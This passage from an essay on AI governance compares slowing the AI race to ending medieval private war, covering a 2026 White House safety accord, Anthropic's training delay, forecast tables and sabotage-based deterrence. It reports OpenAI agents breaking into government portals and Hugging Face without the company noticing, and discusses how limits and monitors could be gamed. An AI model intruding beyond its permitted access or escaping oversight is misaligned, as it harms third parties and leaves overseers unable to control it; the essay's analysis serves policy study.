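Pachocki has suggested that developers agree on limits for the models themselves, based partly on perplexity, a measure of a model's errors in predicting text. Developers would not cross these limits until people could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen and colleagues think these limits would help but others would work better. Perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after the first stage of training, and developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

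Developers do not always know what their systems are doing. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026. The company didn't notice the intrusions; researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found them. An inspector who relied on OpenAI's records would have missed them too.

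### Who would profit from a slowdown

Olson's bandit protects a village because robbers reduce what he can take from it. The American government has almost the opposite incentive, because the race among AI developers makes money. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that spending on data centers has sped up the economy and lifted the stock market. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that President Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centers on the day he announced new safety commitments. A government in this position would have to give up growth to slow the race, unless accidents did enough economic damage to outweigh that growth.

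The leading companies could profit from a slowdown that applied to everyone, because a cap would keep their competitors behind them. China could object to an American-led limit for the same reason. The rest of the world might gain the most in safety, but that gain is spread over billions of people, so hardly anyone has much reason to work for it. The same problem makes policing hard to start in a large group of strangers.

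### Rivals and rewards

Competition with China could keep an American authority competent, much as war with neighbors punished badly run states in Turchin's theory. But it also gives the authority a reason to let American companies race. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and the methods they could steal would be less advanced. This is plausible while China is behind, but the effect would shrink as Chinese companies made more of their own discoveries.

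A worldwide authority would have no rival, which was Caplan's worry about a world government. It would not necessarily collapse soon as a result. Tokugawa Japan kept internal peace for more than two centuries with hardly any foreign wars, but its subjects had no way to choose a different government.

Nobles who gave up private war received courts, pensions and offices. Larsen and Dean would, in effect, give developers more customers. In their illustration, the share of a company's compute spent on making AI more capable falls from 64% to 19%, and the share spent on serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company could earn more from the AI it already has while it builds the next model more slowly.

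This looks like a better deal than asking companies to switch their chips off. It would suit a company with many customers better than one with a weak model that hoped to catch up. The companies would keep their chips and could return them to research soon after the limits ended. The Japanese domains that overthrew the shogunate had likewise kept their own troops.

### How racing differs from private war

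AI developers race one another but seldom attack one another. Noblemen often died in battle before 1550, so most noble families had reason to fear feuds. By contrast, when an AI company falls behind, its investors lose money and its engineers find other jobs. Much of the harm from the race falls on third parties. In June 2026, according to Görgen, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. The following month, other OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

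Lords' feuds hurt peasants, but they also hurt the lords, which gave the lords some reason to accept a king's peace. Suppose instead that two developers get 3 each if both go slowly and 4 each if both race, but everyone else loses 10 if they race. In the original game of attack, both neighbors did worse when they fought, so both would have welcomed an authority. These developers do better by racing, so they would refuse one, and the people harmed would have to impose it.

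Courts could change this by making developers pay for the damage. If the two had to split the loss of 10, each would owe 5, and a more than one-in-five chance of having to pay would make both prefer to go slowly. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants legal liability and regulation because the public bears the costs of the race. OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it is worth, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Amodei has argued for regulation in addition to liability.

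Some developers may be more like Hobbes's frightened neighbors than these numbers imply. An executive who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has a personal reason to want a slowdown, provided competitors slow down too. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

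Even if everyone agreed to end the race, doing so would differ from ending private war. A king could ban feuds without banning anything that most of his subjects wanted, but an authority over AI would have to restrict research that is profitable and often useful, and keep deciding which parts of it are too dangerous.

### Promises at the White House

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to control their models during training, assign a team to prevent unintended break-ins, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee review the results. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31,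 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The accord is weaker than a truce, because a truce stops the fighting for a while and these promises don't limit how fast anyone builds AI. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other." Worker bees police each other effectively because any of them can eat an egg that another worker has laid, but no signatory can stop another company's training run.

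The accord does resemble a feud in one way. Trump said that the companies are at stake if something goes wrong, and an accident at one of them could lead to strict laws for all of them. They share the consequences, a little like a killer's relatives, so they have some reason to restrain a careless member. They also have a reason to hide accidents. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned of the Medicare break-in in August but told the Australian government only on September 10, through a public mailbox. It then left the case off a list of incidents it published.

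The best argument for the accord is that governments could build on it. It gives auditors a chance to learn how to examine these companies, and its text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law. Germany's 1495 ban on feuds also came without an army to enforce it, and the court founded that year eventually gave nobles another way to pursue their quarrels. But noble feuds went on for another 72 years, and the ban carried penalties, which the accord does not. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the report goes to the company's board rather than to a public authority. The accord could make the companies somewhat easier to inspect, but it does almost nothing to make them change their behavior if an inspector finds a problem.

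### Anthropic slows down alone

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and similar projects.

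Forecasters have tried to estimate what such measures achieve. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, which models how AI could speed up its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to study waiting periods. Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project roughly estimated the effect of a limit on research compute.

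| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year to very rapid AI self-improvement | Larsen and Dean |

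The six-week delay has little effect in the model because research continues in the meantime. A waiting period is also less effective than it sounds, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the 2–3 day estimate is slightly too low. All these figures depend on one group's assumptions about how quickly AI will improve itself, so the agreement between them is weak evidence. The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers, because limiting research should have more effect than delaying one training run.

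Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay may hurt one company badly and still make little difference to when somebody builds dangerous AI. Hobbes warned that a person who disarms alone only exposes himself to attack, and a company that slows down alone takes a similar risk with its business.

The case for relying on such restraint is that other companies might copy it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Icelandic farmers had a similar influence because they could choose between chieftains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also pushes others to race by racing itself, and doubts that its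 safety practices are good enough to justify this. Skilled engineers can put pressure on an employer, but they have little influence over a competitor that hires people with different views.

Anthropic has also discussed something much closer to a truce. Fudan University describes this earlier idea as a verified pause that leading developers in several countries would begin together. The United States and China would both have to take part. Pausing together would remove the disadvantage of stopping first, but someone would still have to verify the pause and respond to cheating. Amodei now calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable." Lifland thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as it safely could.

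### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states can restrain each other without a treaty or a world authority. If one state seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Each state would know this and hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It recommends that states make clear in advance which steps would bring which response, and that they build data centers away from cities.

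Sabotage between the United States and China would look like a feud because each side would be enforcing its own claims. In a feud, however, people usually retaliate for an injury that has already happened, and a mediator can set compensation for it. Sabotage would come before any injury, on suspicion, which is closer to what Hobbes called anticipation. The two countries also have no third party like Jón Loptsson who is strong enough to make both accept a ruling.

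Suppose a state would lose L if its rival's project succeeded, and thinks there is a probability q that the project is a real bid for dominance. An attack would stop the project, but the state would lose C through the attack's consequences. Attacking is worthwhile if qL > C. If L is 100 and C is 2 for a cyberattack, the attack is worthwhile whenever q is above 2%, so states would often sabotage harmless projects. If bombing a data center risked nuclear war, C could be greater than 100. Bombing would then not be worthwhile even if the state were certain of its rival's intentions, so the rival might not believe a threat to do it.

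The strongest argument for this kind of deterrence is that it could restrain the American and Chinese governments, which no court or inspector can do. It also requires little trust, and large data centers are easy to find and hard to protect. Nuclear deterrence, on which it is modeled, has coincided with 80 years without the use of a nuclear weapon in war.

But nuclear deterrence mostly threatens retaliation for an attack, and an attack is usually much easier to recognize than a dangerous discovery. Better methods could let a state make that discovery with fewer chips, and bombs would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere. If AI research keeps accelerating, governments would also have less time to assess a rival's project. The threat may be useful as a last resort to back up an agreement with inspections, which would lower the chance of a mistake. Relying on the threat alone would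 be dangerous and would leave companies free to cause any harm too small to provoke another state.
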